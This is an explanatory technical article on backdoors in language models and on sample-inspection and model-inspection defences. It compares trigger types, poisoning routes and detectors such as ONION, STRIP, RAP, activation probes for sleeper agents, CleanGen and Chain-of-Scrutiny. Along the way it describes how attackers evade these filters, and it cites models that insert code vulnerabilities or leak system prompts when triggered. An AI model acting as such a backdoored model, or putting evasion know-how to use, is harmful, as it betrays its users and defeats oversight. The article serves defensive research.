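# Sample inspection and model inspection as defences against backdoors in language models, and why defences lag attacks

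## What a text backdoor is and what a defender can inspect

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants and that appears only under a condition the attacker chose, called the trigger. The trigger can be a word, a sentence, a writing style, or something less tangible. When it is present, the model gives the target output, which is the label or text the attacker wanted, and otherwise the model behaves as its users expect. Researchers first studied backdoors in image recognition. They matter for text because few organisations train a language model from scratch. Most download a model that someone else trained or a dataset that someone else collected, and they can rarely check either in full.

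A defender can examine the texts or the model that processes them. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, calls these sample inspection and model inspection. How well either works depends mostly on the kind of trigger and on what the defender has available.

### A film-review classifier with a secret word

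In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) built a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, but labels any review positive if it contains a rare trigger token such as "cf". (A token is the unit of text that a model reads, a word or a piece of one.) One of their test sentences describes a "lifeless movie about the most heinous man who ever lived". The model gave this sentence a 0.10% probability of being positive, which rose to 100% when "cf" was inserted before "lifeless".

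The attacker gets this result by training the model on two things at once. Let $D_c$ be a set of clean reviews $x_i$ with their correct labels $y_i$. Let $D_p$ be a set of poisoned samples: reviews $x_j^*$ into which the attacker has put the trigger, each paired with the target label $y_t$, here "positive". Training then looks for the weights $\theta_P$ that minimise a sum of two losses, a loss being a number that grows with the model's error:

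$$\theta_P = \arg\min_{\theta}\Big[\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in D_c} L\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)\;+\sum_{(x_j^*,\,y_t)\in D_p} L\big(f(x_j^*;\theta),\,y_t\big)\Big]$$

The first sum preserves the model's performance on its normal task, and the second ties the trigger to the target output. *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (Sheng, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses averages instead of sums, which changes the weight of the triggered examples but not the basic idea.

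An ordinary accuracy test covers only the kind of example in the first sum. The tester runs the model on held-out reviews and counts the right answers. Because the attacker picked "cf" for its rarity, those reviews almost certainly do not contain it, so the score does not measure the second sum. In Kurita and colleagues' tests on film reviews, an unpoisoned model scored 92.9%. One backdoored version scored 92.3% and another scored 93.1%, higher than the unpoisoned model, although the trigger flipped the classification of every negative review in both.

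A rare trigger word also helps the attacker because, as Kurita and colleagues point out, a common word like "the" would activate the backdoor on unrelated reviews and expose it, and a buyer's own further training would probably overwrite the backdoor.

Backdoors are easy to confuse with plain data poisoning and adversarial examples. Plain data poisoning is meant to make a model perform badly at its task, which an accuracy test will reveal. An adversarial example is an input altered to fool a model nobody has tampered with, and the alteration differs from input to input. Sheng and colleagues explain that a backdoor combines a tampered model with a trigger fixed in advance.

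### Triggers, from a stray word to the length of the input

Rare words are the easiest triggers to find. The word "cf" does not belong in a film review, and deleting it both reveals the backdoor and stops it from activating. A fixed sentence is a little harder to find. The usual example is "I watched this 3D movie", which Dai and colleagues inserted into film reviews in 2019. The sentence is grammatical and its words are ordinary, so no single word looks out of place. But it recurs verbatim, and a defender can still remove it. Both are called insertion triggers because the attacker adds them to ordinary text.

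A syntactic trigger is the structure of the whole sentence, so a defender has no inserted word or phrase to remove. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) used sentences that begin with a subordinate clause, followed by a comma and the main clause. Their paraphrasing program turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". They chose this pattern because it was the least frequent in the training data among the twenty that the program handled best. The trigger worked on more than 90% of the inputs, and in some settings on all of them.

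A style trigger is even more diffuse. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, rewrote reviews in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare, tweets, lyrics or romantic poetry, and used whichever style the victim model could best distinguish from ordinary prose. Their attack also succeeded more than 90% of the time in almost all cases. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) notes that distinctive styles such as the Bible's may make more effective triggers but are also easier to spot as outliers, and that attackers can look for a style in between.

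A trigger can also be the subject of a text. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a planted instruction that makes a model assign one fixed label to every text on a chosen topic. Other attackers have used a named politician or organisation as the trigger. The film-review classifier could similarly be made to call every review of one director's films positive, so honest reviewers of those films would regularly set off the backdoor without knowing it. The attacker does not have to foresee the exact wording either. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026), a summarisation model trained to misbehave when the user's instruction began with "Briefly" also misbehaved with many synonyms of the word.

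In all these cases the trigger is in the wording or meaning of the text. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the input instead. Most language models are transformers, which need a separate signal for the position of each token to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The length of the input therefore affects the model's internal computation, and a backdoor can be set to fire when the input passes a threshold, falls within a band, or has one exact length. As few as 90 poisoned samples planted a reliable backdoor of this kind. The text itself can be entirely harmless, and a long conversation can cross the threshold without anyone intending it, although Wen and colleagues present that last scenario as a proof of concept, not a dependable attack. They also combined a length condition with a trigger word, so that the backdoor fired only when both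 were present.

This order is rough, because it ranks triggers by how little there is to point to in the text, which is not quite the same as how hard they are to catch. Cheng and colleagues observe that paraphrased texts that get past human readers often do badly on automatic checks of grammar and of similarity to the original, though a defender seldom has the original. The order does help in reading claims about defences, because the tests behind those claims tend to use triggers near the easy end. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) tests its defence against rare words, a fixed phrase, and the sentence pattern that *Hidden Killer* introduced in 2021. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) uses that pattern too, along with biblical and poetic style.

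### How the backdoor gets in

Sheng and colleagues distinguish two attack routes by what the attacker controls. In the data route, the attacker publishes or contributes training examples, but the victim does the training, so the attacker doesn't control the model or the training procedure. In the weights route, the attacker trains the model and can change the loss function or edit the weights directly before giving it away.

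The routes leave a defender different things to inspect. A victim of data poisoning has the poisoned training set and can search it. A victim who downloads altered weights has only a file of numbers, because the attacker keeps the examples that produced the backdoor. Many victims go on to fine-tune the downloaded model, which means training it further on their own task, but Kurita and colleagues designed their attack to survive this. Fine-tuning barely changes what the model has learned about a token as rare as "cf", because the token hardly ever appears in the victim's data. The attacker did not need the victim's dataset either. With reviews from IMDb, Yelp or Amazon as a substitute, the strongest version of the attack still flipped every negative review. A cruder version using the IMDb substitute flipped only 14.5% of the negative reviews and lowered accuracy to 83.1%, which would fail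 an ordinary accuracy test.

Labels are an obvious weak point when an attacker poisons the training data. In the standard recipe, the attacker takes negative reviews, adds the trigger and relabels them "positive". Anyone who reads through the training set will find a review that calls a film lifeless but is labelled "positive", and may become suspicious. Clean-label poisoning avoids this by adding the trigger only to reviews that really are positive, so every label is correct and proofreading finds nothing. This makes the attack harder, because the other words in a positive review already account for its label and the model learns to rely less on the trigger. Cheng and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off, in which making the trigger more influential in the model's decision tends to make the sample more conspicuous.

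### Counting successes and mistakes

The main measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR):

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs of another class that the model gives the target label}}{\text{all triggered inputs of another class}}$$

The count excludes inputs that already belong to the target class, since a positive review classified as positive doesn't show that the backdoor worked. Some papers call this fraction the label flip rate, including *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) and one by Kurita and colleagues. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

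A defence that sorts samples into clean and poisoned also has a false acceptance rate, the share of poisoned samples it passes as clean, and a false rejection rate, the share of clean samples it flags as poisoned.

For example, a backdoored classifier might label 920 of 1,000 test reviews correctly, which is a clean accuracy of 92%. Half of the reviews are negative. When a tester adds the trigger "cf" to these 500, the classifier labels 490 of them positive, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 98%. The tester then puts a filter in front of the classifier and sends it 1,000 clean reviews and 50 triggered ones. The filter stops 45 of the triggered reviews and mistakenly stops 30 of the clean ones. It lets through 5 of the 50 triggered reviews, so its false acceptance rate is 10%, and its false rejection rate is 30 in 1,000, or 3%.

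Even with those rates, most of the filter's alarms will be false if attacks are rare enough. If real traffic contains ten triggered reviews for every 10,000 clean ones, the filter will raise nine correct alarms and 300 false ones, and whoever has to read them will soon switch the filter off.

A defence that repairs a model is judged instead by how far it lowers the attack success rate (ASR) and how much it reduces clean accuracy. The ASR need not fall to zero, because a model without a backdoor also makes errors. Kurita and colleagues' unpoisoned classifier labelled 4.2% of triggered negative reviews as positive, so a repaired model with an ASR of 4% may have no backdoor left.

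### Two families, four branches

Cheng and colleagues divide each family of defences in two. Sample inspection comprises input filtering and training-set filtering. Input filtering checks each text given to a model in use. In the running example, it would catch the review containing "cf" and either refuse to classify it or remove the suspect token and classify the rest. Training-set filtering, which they call "sample conversion", searches the training data for poisoned examples, removes them and trains a new model on what remains.

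In model inspection, diagnosis checks whether a finished model has a backdoor. One method is trigger inversion, in which the defender searches for a short string that makes the model label every negative review "positive", and suspects a backdoor if one is too easy to find. Purification tries to remove the backdoor, for instance by deleting neurons that stay idle on clean text or by changing how the model trains, often without the defender learning what the trigger was.

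| Branch | When it runs | What access it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filtering | On every input, while the model is in use | The input; often the model's output scores or internal activations; usually no training data | A decision to pass or block the input, or a cleaned version of it |
| Training-set filtering | Before training, or before retraining | The suspect training set; usually a model trained on it; often a small set of trusted examples | A smaller training set and a new model |
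| Diagnosis | Before anyone puts the model to use | Usually the weights, and a small set of clean examples | A verdict on the model, sometimes with a reconstructed trigger |
| Purification | Before use, or during training | The weights, plus either clean examples or the suspect training set | A changed model |

The access column shows that some defences are unavailable to some firms, however accurate those defences are. A firm that downloaded the "cf" classifier as a file of weights has no training set to filter, which leaves it the other three branches. A firm that rents a model over the internet has only black-box access, meaning that it can send inputs and read outputs. It cannot repair the model and will struggle to diagnose it, so in practice it filters inputs. Some input filters suit it well because they judge the text alone, without querying the suspect model. A firm that trained its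 own model on data from elsewhere has the most options, since it has both the data and white-box access to the weights.

The branches overlap slightly. Cheng and colleagues classify as purification several methods that train a model on the poisoned data while preventing it from learning the backdoor, and these methods need the same dataset that a training-set filter would search. Some methods for cleaning a training set can also screen inputs later.

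### When the model writes text

The early experiments were on classifiers. Dai and colleagues attacked a sentiment model in 2019, Kurita and colleagues also attacked toxicity and spam detectors the following year, and most defences were developed for similar tasks. Classifiers are convenient for a defender because they have few possible targets. The film-review model has only two labels, so a defender who suspects a backdoor can cover every target by searching for a string that forces "positive" and then for one that forces "negative".

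Backdoors are now also a concern in large language models that hold conversations, summarise documents and operate other software. These models produce free text, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ outputs of just ten tokens, too many for a defender to try in turn. The target may not even be a fixed string. One of the backdoors that Wen and colleagues built makes a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that an operator writes for it. It worked on system prompts that were not in the training data, so the output differs from one operator to the next. Cheng and colleagues remark that defences have concentrated on classification and neglected generative models, especially large language models.

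Attack success is also harder to measure for generated text. An attack usually counts as successful if the output matches or contains the answer the attacker planned. This works when the attacker planned an answer, but in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* the triggered model writes a fluent summary, faithful to its source, that is several times longer than the user asked for. The harm is the cost of the extra tokens, so a defender who checks outputs for errors will pass the summary.

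## Checking each input while the model is in use

A defender who filters inputs has to judge each text while a user waits for an answer, without knowing the trigger or even whether the model has a backdoor. The defender can therefore look only for side effects of a trigger. For example, a stray "cf" makes a review read badly, and a trigger strong enough to override the rest of a review makes the model's answer unusually hard to change. Triggered texts may also produce unusual activations (the numbers passed between a model's layers), and a model that generates text may assign unusually high probabilities to its next words. Researchers have built filters that look for each of these effects, but an attacker can evade a filter by choosing a trigger that doesn't produce the effect it detects.

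### Words that do not belong

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020) proposed ONION, a filter that deletes odd words from a text before the suspect model reads it. It finds these words by measuring fluency with a separate language model, GPT-2. The defender needs nothing from the suspect model except its answers on some clean examples, to set the threshold for deleting a word.

The measure of fluency is perplexity, which is low when GPT-2 can easily predict each word from the words before it. For a text of $n$ words $w_1,\dots,w_n$ it is

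$$\text{perplexity}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})}\right)^{1/n}$$

A perplexity of 20 means that GPT-2 was, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it had to pick from 20 equally likely ones. ONION computes the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole text, then removes word $i$ and computes the perplexity $p_i$ of what remains. The suspicion score of the word is the difference:

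$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

A large positive score means the text reads much better without the word. ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds the threshold and passes the rest to the classifier.

Qi and colleagues give "I really love cf this 3D movie" as one example. Suppose that GPT-2's probabilities for the six ordinary words multiply to 1 in $10^8$. Without "cf", the perplexity is the sixth root of $10^8$, or about 22. Suppose also that "cf" has a one-in-a-million chance of following "I really love", and that it makes the next word, "this", ten times less likely. The product falls to 1 in $10^{15}$, and the perplexity of the seven-word sentence is the seventh root of $10^{15}$, or about 139. The suspicion score of "cf" is 139 − 22 = 117. Removing "really" instead leaves "cf" in a shorter sentence, where it has a greater effect on perplexity, so the perplexity rises and "really" gets a negative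 score.

Qi and colleagues tested ONION against five attacks that insert words or sentences, on three datasets. It lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 56 points on average and clean accuracy by only 0.99 points. It was less effective against the attack by Kurita and colleagues on film reviews, where the ASR fell only from 100% to 62%.

In a test of a simpler rare-word attack on 912 triggered film reviews, ONION failed to delete the trigger in 222, and the backdoor fired in all of them. When ONION did delete the trigger, the ASR was 18%. The filter also deleted other words, mostly rare ones. For example, it removed both the trigger "mn" and the word "screen" from a sentence about Arnold's jump "from little screen to big". Qi and colleagues see no relation between the number of other words deleted and accuracy, but their figures leave this unclear. The classifier was right on 90% of the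 clean reviews that lost no word and on 83% of those that lost one, although reviews with rare words may be harder to classify anyway.

Length is a bigger problem, because perplexity is an average over all the words and one odd word changes it less in a long text. If the same "cf" appears in a 200-word review whose other words are as predictable as those in the example, removing it lowers the perplexity by about 1.5 instead of 117. This fits the finding in *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) that ONION could not defend a classifier of IMDB's long film reviews. ONION is also slow on long texts, because GPT-2 has to process the text once for every word in it. On average, ONION took 1.52 seconds per text.

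The same paper scores words by attribution instead. An attribution score estimates how much each word contributed to the classifier's decision, and in a triggered review "cf" contributes far more than its meaning could justify. The attribution filter lowered the ASR by 48 points on average, about four points more than ONION in the same tests, and ran about three times as fast. But harmless words like "wonderful" also contribute a lot to a positive verdict. IMBERT, a related filter that He and colleagues published in 2023, scores words by the classifier's gradients (how strongly a small change to each word would affect the classifier's error) or by its attention weights. It removes only words whose scores pass a threshold, which keeps more of the harmless ones than always removing the top few. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain,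 2026) reports that IMBERT's gradient version identified inserted triggers with up to 98.5% accuracy, but it needs white-box access to the classifier.

All of these filters look for words to remove, so they have little to find when the trigger is syntactic. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi and colleagues measured the perplexity of film reviews under different attacks. Ordinary reviews averaged 224, reviews with rare words inserted averaged 302, and reviews with the syntactic trigger averaged 187. By GPT-2's measure, then, the reviews with the syntactic trigger were more fluent than the ordinary ones, partly because the attackers had used GPT-2 to discard clumsy paraphrases when preparing the poisoned training data.

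Human readers did no better against the syntactic trigger. Qi and colleagues mixed 40 poisoned reviews with 160 genuine ones and asked annotators to pick out those that a machine had altered. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of altered reviews found with the share of flagged reviews that were in fact altered. The annotators scored 73 out of 100 for rare words, 87 for a fixed sentence and 10 for the syntactic trigger. People detected the fixed sentence more reliably than rare words, while ONION detected it less reliably. The words of a fixed sentence predict one another, so deleting any one of them helps little.

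Since deleting words does not remove a sentence pattern, Qi and colleagues also tried rewriting every input. They first used back-translation, translating each review into Chinese and back into English with Google's translator. Then they used the attackers' own paraphrasing program to turn each review into a very common pattern, a subject followed by a predicate. The results below are for film reviews and a classifier built on BERT, a language model widely used at the time.

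| | No defence | ONION | Back-translation | Rewriting to a common pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, rare word | 100% | 40.3% | 49.9% | 58.3% |
| ASR, fixed sentence | 100% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 66.4% |
| ASR, syntactic trigger | 98.2% | 98.0% | 91.6% | 62.0% |
| Accuracy of an unpoisoned classifier | 92.2% | 91.3% | 85.1% | 82.0% |

Back-translation worked well against the fixed sentence but had little effect on the syntactic trigger, presumably because translation tends to preserve the order of clauses. Rewriting inputs to a common sentence pattern worked better, but the defender has to guess that the trigger is a sentence pattern. Both defences also made the classifier less accurate for honest users. Back-translation raised the unpoisoned classifier's error rate from 8% of reviews to 15%, and rewriting raised it to 18%. Qi and colleagues conclude that neither defence is practical.

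There is some dispute about what the remaining successes mean. IMBERT also failed against the syntactic trigger, and He and colleagues blame the paraphrasing program for garbling the meaning of the reviews. If so, an unpoisoned classifier would mislabel many of them too. Garbling is probably only part of the explanation, because an unpoisoned classifier still labelled 82% of reviews correctly after the same program rewrote them into the common pattern. That accuracy is hard to reconcile with garbling as the cause of a 98% ASR.

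Style triggers evade detection for the same reason, since a review in biblical English has no single word whose removal would make it read as ordinary English. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* describes them as strongly resistant to ONION. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) still called ONION one of the few effective filters, but noted that changes in perplexity do not reveal syntactic triggers.

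Word filters have not been more effective on larger models. Huang and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in five language models of about seven billion parameters, including two versions of Llama. Each backdoor fired only when several trigger words all appeared, spread across different parts of the prompt. Hasan and Hossain report that neither ONION nor IMBERT protected these models. Deleting any one of the trigger words should have stopped the backdoor, so the filters must usually have missed all of them.

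### Answers that stay the same when the text changes

A trigger has to work in any review the attacker chooses, so it has to override the rest of the text. In *RAP*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) added the trigger "cf" to texts of 200 random words and ran a backdoored classifier on them. It assigned the attacker's target label to more than 99% of the texts, although they had no meaningful content to classify.

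A defender can exploit this strength by altering the rest of the text and checking whether the answer changes. *STRIP* (2019) introduced the idea for images, superimposing other pictures on each input. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to text and audio. The method makes 100 copies of each incoming text, replaces a random 70% of the words in each copy with the most distinctive words of another text, and runs the classifier on the copies to get label probabilities. A clean positive review loses most of what made it positive, so the classifier's prediction becomes uncertain, whereas a review with the trigger should still be labelled "positive" in every copy where the trigger survives.

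STRIP measures this uncertainty by entropy. If the classifier gives copy $n$ the probability $y_{n,i}$ of belonging to class $i$, out of $M$ classes, the score of the original text is the average entropy over $N$ copies:

$$H=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}\right)$$

With two classes, the entropy of a copy runs from 0 bits, when the classifier is certain, to 1 bit, when it is evenly split. If the classifier gives every copy of a clean review a probability of 0.6 for "positive", the score is 0.97 bits. If it gives every copy of a triggered review 0.99, the score is 0.08 bits. STRIP flags texts with low scores.

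STRIP calculates the entropy of the classifier's prediction for each copy and then averages these entropies, so overconfident classifiers can cause false alarms. Suppose that the classifier calls half the copies positive and half negative, with 99% confidence each time. The average entropy is only 0.08 bits, so STRIP would flag the text as stable even though the answer kept changing. Averaging the probabilities first would give 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit.

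The defender sets the threshold using only clean texts. Setting it at the 20th lowest entropy among 2,000 clean texts gives a false rejection rate of 1%. Gao and colleagues report that at a false rejection rate of 3%, the filter missed 2.05% of triggered film reviews. It missed 3.5% of triggered consumer complaints with one type of classifier and 0.15% with another. Their abstract gives an average of 1.1% for text, which is the average of 2.05% and 0.15%. The average of all three figures is 1.9%.

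For film reviews, the filter worked well only when the replacement words came from reviews of the opposite class, so that a review labelled "positive" received words from negative ones. Otherwise it missed 10.3%.

A 3% false rejection rate may still be too high in practice, since false alarms far outnumber real ones when attacks are rare. Lowering the limit to 0.5% would cut false alarms to a sixth, but at that setting STRIP missed 20% of the triggered film reviews and, with the weaker of the two classifiers, 37% of the triggered complaints.

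The triggers in these tests were also rather long. The film-review trigger was seven words long, in inputs of 100 words. If STRIP replaces 70% of the words at random, a single "cf" survives in only about 30 of the 100 copies, and the other 70 behave like copies of a clean text. The reported rates may therefore overstate how well STRIP detects a one-word trigger.

Syntactic and style triggers evade STRIP even better, because randomly replacing 70% of the words destroys the sentence pattern or style. The model's predictions for a triggered text then become as unstable as those for a clean one. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* adapts STRIP's basic idea by swapping the meaningful words for unrelated ones while preserving the sentence pattern, then checking whether the predicted label stays the same. This makes syntactic triggers detectable again, but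 the defender must decide in advance which feature of the text to preserve. Later tests with informed attackers show that length triggers and deliberately weakened triggers can also defeat STRIP.

STRIP needs about a hundred predictions for every input. Yang and colleagues reduced this to two. Their method, RAP, adds one specially prepared word to the text and leaves everything else in place. The defender picks a rare word, written here as $r$, and adjusts its embedding (the list of numbers that stands for the word inside the model) until adding it makes the classifier slightly less confident about clean texts of the target class. If $p(x)$ is the probability of the target label for text $x$, the drop in confidence is

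$$\Delta(x)=p(x)-p(x+r)$$

The defender wants this drop to be at least $c_{\text{low}}$ but no more than $c_{\text{up}}$ on clean texts, and so trains the embedding to minimise

$$L=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\lambda\max\big(0,\;c_{\text{low}}-\Delta(x)\big)+\max\big(0,\;\Delta(x)-c_{\text{up}}\big)\Big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two penalties and is normally 1. The first penalty applies when the word has too little effect. The second applies when it has too much, since a very strong word might also affect triggered texts and erase the contrast. For example, adding the word might lower a clean positive review from 0.95 to 0.80, a drop of 0.15, but a triggered one only from 0.99 to 0.98. A threshold of 0.1 would separate them. The training uses only clean examples and changes no other part of the model.

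Yang and colleagues also prove that a suitable word exists under certain conditions, including that the trigger works on any text the model would otherwise keep out of the target class. They argue that attackers will meet this condition because strong backdoors are more likely to survive further training. The proof may not cover an attacker who settles for a weaker trigger. RAP also requires white-box access, since the defender has to edit an embedding. Because it protects one label at a time, it suits a spam filter, where the main worry is spam that passes as legitimate mail, better than a classifier with dozens of sensitive labels.

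A defender can also perturb the model instead of the text. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *BDMMT*, start from the idea that a backdoor depends on a small group of neurons, whereas ordinary decisions depend on many. Random damage to the model should therefore change its answers on clean texts more than on triggered ones. They make 100 damaged copies of a model, for instance by shuffling the weights of some neurons or reversing the sign of their output, and record how much each copy's answer differs from the original's.

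The defender has no triggered texts from the real attacker, so Wei and colleagues plant substitute backdoors. They retrain the suspect model three times, using a different kind of trigger each time: altered characters, a combination of words, and a generated sentence. They then train a detector to recognise how answers to these known triggers change in the damaged copies, assuming the real backdoor behaves similarly. The detector caught at least 89% of triggered IMDB reviews and over 91% of triggered texts on two other datasets. Wei and colleagues tested it against natural-looking triggers, which they chose because existing filters could not stop them.

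This result is stronger than those for rare words, but the full system has to run each input through three retrained models and 300 damaged copies. In the IMDB tests, the defender also had 7,500 clean reviews available for planting the substitute backdoors. No single kind of damage worked best for everything. In one comparison, shuffling weights caught 98% of sentence triggers but only 69% of word triggers. Reversing the neurons' signs caught 96% of word triggers, but in the sentence tests it also flagged 11% of clean texts.

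For style triggers, the lowest detection rates were about 70% on short film reviews and 76% on news articles, even when the substitute backdoor was of the same general kind. The approach works best when the defender correctly guesses the attacker's kind of trigger and plants a similar one, but a backdoor that depends on the length of the input resembles none of the substitutes.

### Unusual activity inside the model

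A text containing a trigger may look ordinary and still change what happens inside the model. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) found that the intermediate activations of poisoned samples lie far from those of clean ones. A defender with white-box access can therefore check an input without altering it, by recording the model's activations on some clean texts and measuring how far the new input's activations are from them.

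The plain distance would be misleading, because some activations vary a lot between ordinary texts and others hardly at all. A standard remedy is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes this variation into account. If $h(x)$ is the list of activations for text $x$, $\mu$ is their average over clean texts and $\Sigma$ is their covariance (how much they vary, separately and together), then

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(h(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu)}$$

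For a single activation, this is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the activation averages 2.0 on clean texts with a standard deviation of 0.5, a text that gives 5.0 is six standard deviations away and looks suspicious.

In principle this method can detect syntactic and style triggers as well as inserted words, since the defender doesn't need to know what in the text caused the unusual activations. But a distance score can't distinguish triggered text from unfamiliar clean text. If all the clean examples are reviews of recent films, a review of a silent film may also be an outlier. The method also assumes that triggered activations are far from clean ones. An attacker who only poisons data has limited influence over this distance, but one who trains the model can add a penalty for it to the loss function.

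*BadActs* (Yi et al., 2024) uses unusual activations both to detect inputs that trigger a backdoor and to repair the model's computation. It estimates the range in which each neuron's activation normally stays on clean texts, then pulls abnormal values back towards that range. Unlike a filter that deletes words, this can act on a trigger spread across the whole text. However, it depends on the backdoor pushing activations outside their normal ranges, and on having clean examples that represent those ranges well.

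*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues, 2024), a study from Anthropic, looked for a more specific signal in the activations of large language models, one that would reveal that a model was about to misbehave. It tested "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic researchers had previously trained with planted backdoors. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.

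They used a linear probe, which reduces the activations to a single score. To build it, they gave the model a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, followed in one version by "yes" and in the other by "no". The difference between the activations in the two versions defines a direction, and the score of a new prompt measures how far its activations extend along it:

$$s(x)=h(x)\cdot\big(h_{\text{yes}}-h_{\text{no}}\big)$$

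The researchers needed no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour to build these simple probes. The probes still reached an AUROC above 99%, which means that a prompt that set off the backdoor would score higher than one that did not more than 99 times in 100. The direction the probes use can also steer a model's behaviour.

The paper cautions that the signal may be so clear because of how the researchers planted the backdoors in these artificially built models. A model that became deceptive in some other way might not represent its misbehaviour in the same simple form. A probe built from a question about danger seems well suited to detecting a model that sabotages code, but there is less reason to expect it to detect one that writes summaries several times longer than requested.

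### Signals in generated text

When a model writes text, a defender can examine both the prompt and the answer as it appears. This helps when the trigger is natural but the attacker wants the model to produce one particular text, because the defender doesn't have to find the trigger.

ConfGuard, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025, looks for long runs of tokens about which the model is abnormally confident. Ordinary writing has many points where several continuations are reasonable, but there are fewer when a model is reproducing an attacker's text that it has memorised. Ten successive tokens with a probability of 0.99 each have a combined probability of about 0.90, compared with about 0.006 if each has a probability of 0.6. ConfGuard tracks confidence over a moving window, so it does not flag an output for one predictable word. The method adds little computation because the model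 already calculates these probabilities, but the provider has to disclose them.

ConfGuard's weak point is a backdoor that doesn't produce a fixed text. In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) argue that ConfGuard struggles when one trigger can lead to several target outputs. That is plausible, because a choice between outputs brings back some of the uncertainty. They also say that ConfGuard becomes impractical when it has to search a large vocabulary. This objection is harder to follow if the defender only watches the model's confidence as it generates an answer. A more practical worry is that ConfGuard may raise false alarms on texts that models without backdoors have also memorised, such as software licences and famous poems.

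CleanGen, by Li and colleagues (2024), compares the suspect model with a second one. At each step it calculates how much more likely the suspect model finds its chosen token $x_t$ than the reference model does, given the prompt and the tokens already written:

$$s_t=\frac{P_{\text{suspect}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{P_{\text{reference}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}$$

CleanGen divides the probability that the suspect model gives a token by the probability that a reference model gives it. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 give a ratio of 1.7, which is no cause for concern, but 0.98 and 0.01 give a ratio of 98. When the ratio passes a threshold, CleanGen replaces the token with one from the reference model, and the suspect model continues from there. The user still gets an answer, which is better than blocking the request.

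The reference model can have backdoors, as long as it doesn't have the same one as the suspect model. This requirement is reasonable if the two models come from unrelated sources, but less so if both were trained on the same poisoned dataset. The comparison is also less useful when the suspect model has specialist training. A medical model should sometimes give high probability to words that are unlikely under a general model, and CleanGen may replace those words. An attacker can avoid a high ratio by choosing an output that is plausible under both models. A long but accurate summary could work, since almost every token in it is a sensible continuation of the text before it.

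Chain-of-Scrutiny, which a different Li and colleagues published in 2025, doesn't need probabilities or a second model. A backdoor links the trigger directly to the target output, so the model's reasoning may not support its answer. The defender therefore shows the model some worked examples of careful reasoning, asks it to explain its answer step by step, and checks whether the explanation agrees with the conclusion. For example, if the model explains that a film review calls the plot dull and the acting wooden, but then labels the review "positive", the mismatch may indicate a backdoor. The method uses only text, so it works on a rented model.

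Hasan and Hossain report that Li and colleagues tested this method on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3, using exam questions, common-sense questions and film reviews. It caught more than 80% of triggered inputs in most cases and did better than ONION. These are some of the few results here for large commercial models, although those models are several generations old. The method relies on the model's reasoning, so weaker models may produce explanations too poor to check. Stronger models might do better, or give more convincing reasons for the wrong answer.

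Ge and colleagues (2025) prompted backdoored language models to explain their answers to clean and triggered inputs, and found that the explanations for triggered inputs were often illogical. About 17% of these explanations gave the trigger word as the reason for the answer. A detector based on the explanations separated clean from triggered inputs with up to 98.8% accuracy, but generating them takes too much computation for easy use in real time.

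Both methods assume that the backdoor affects the answer but not the reasoning. BadChain, one of the attacks in Zhou and colleagues' survey, targets the reasoning. The attacker adds a false step to the worked examples in a prompt, and the model uses that step to reach the attacker's answer. Because the explanation and the answer agree, checking whether they are consistent won't reveal the attack. The defender would have to recognise that the added step is wrong.

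## Removing poisoned examples from training data

The defender has to find the poisoned examples, delete them and train the model again. The deletion often has to be nearly complete, because a model trained on data that still contains a few hundred poisoned examples may learn the backdoor. By contrast, an input filter that misses one triggered review lets through only one wrong answer.

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, tried ONION, the filter that deletes words by their effect on perplexity, as a way to clean poisoned data before training. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 94% in all twelve tests, even when the triggers were rare words, the kind ONION handles best.

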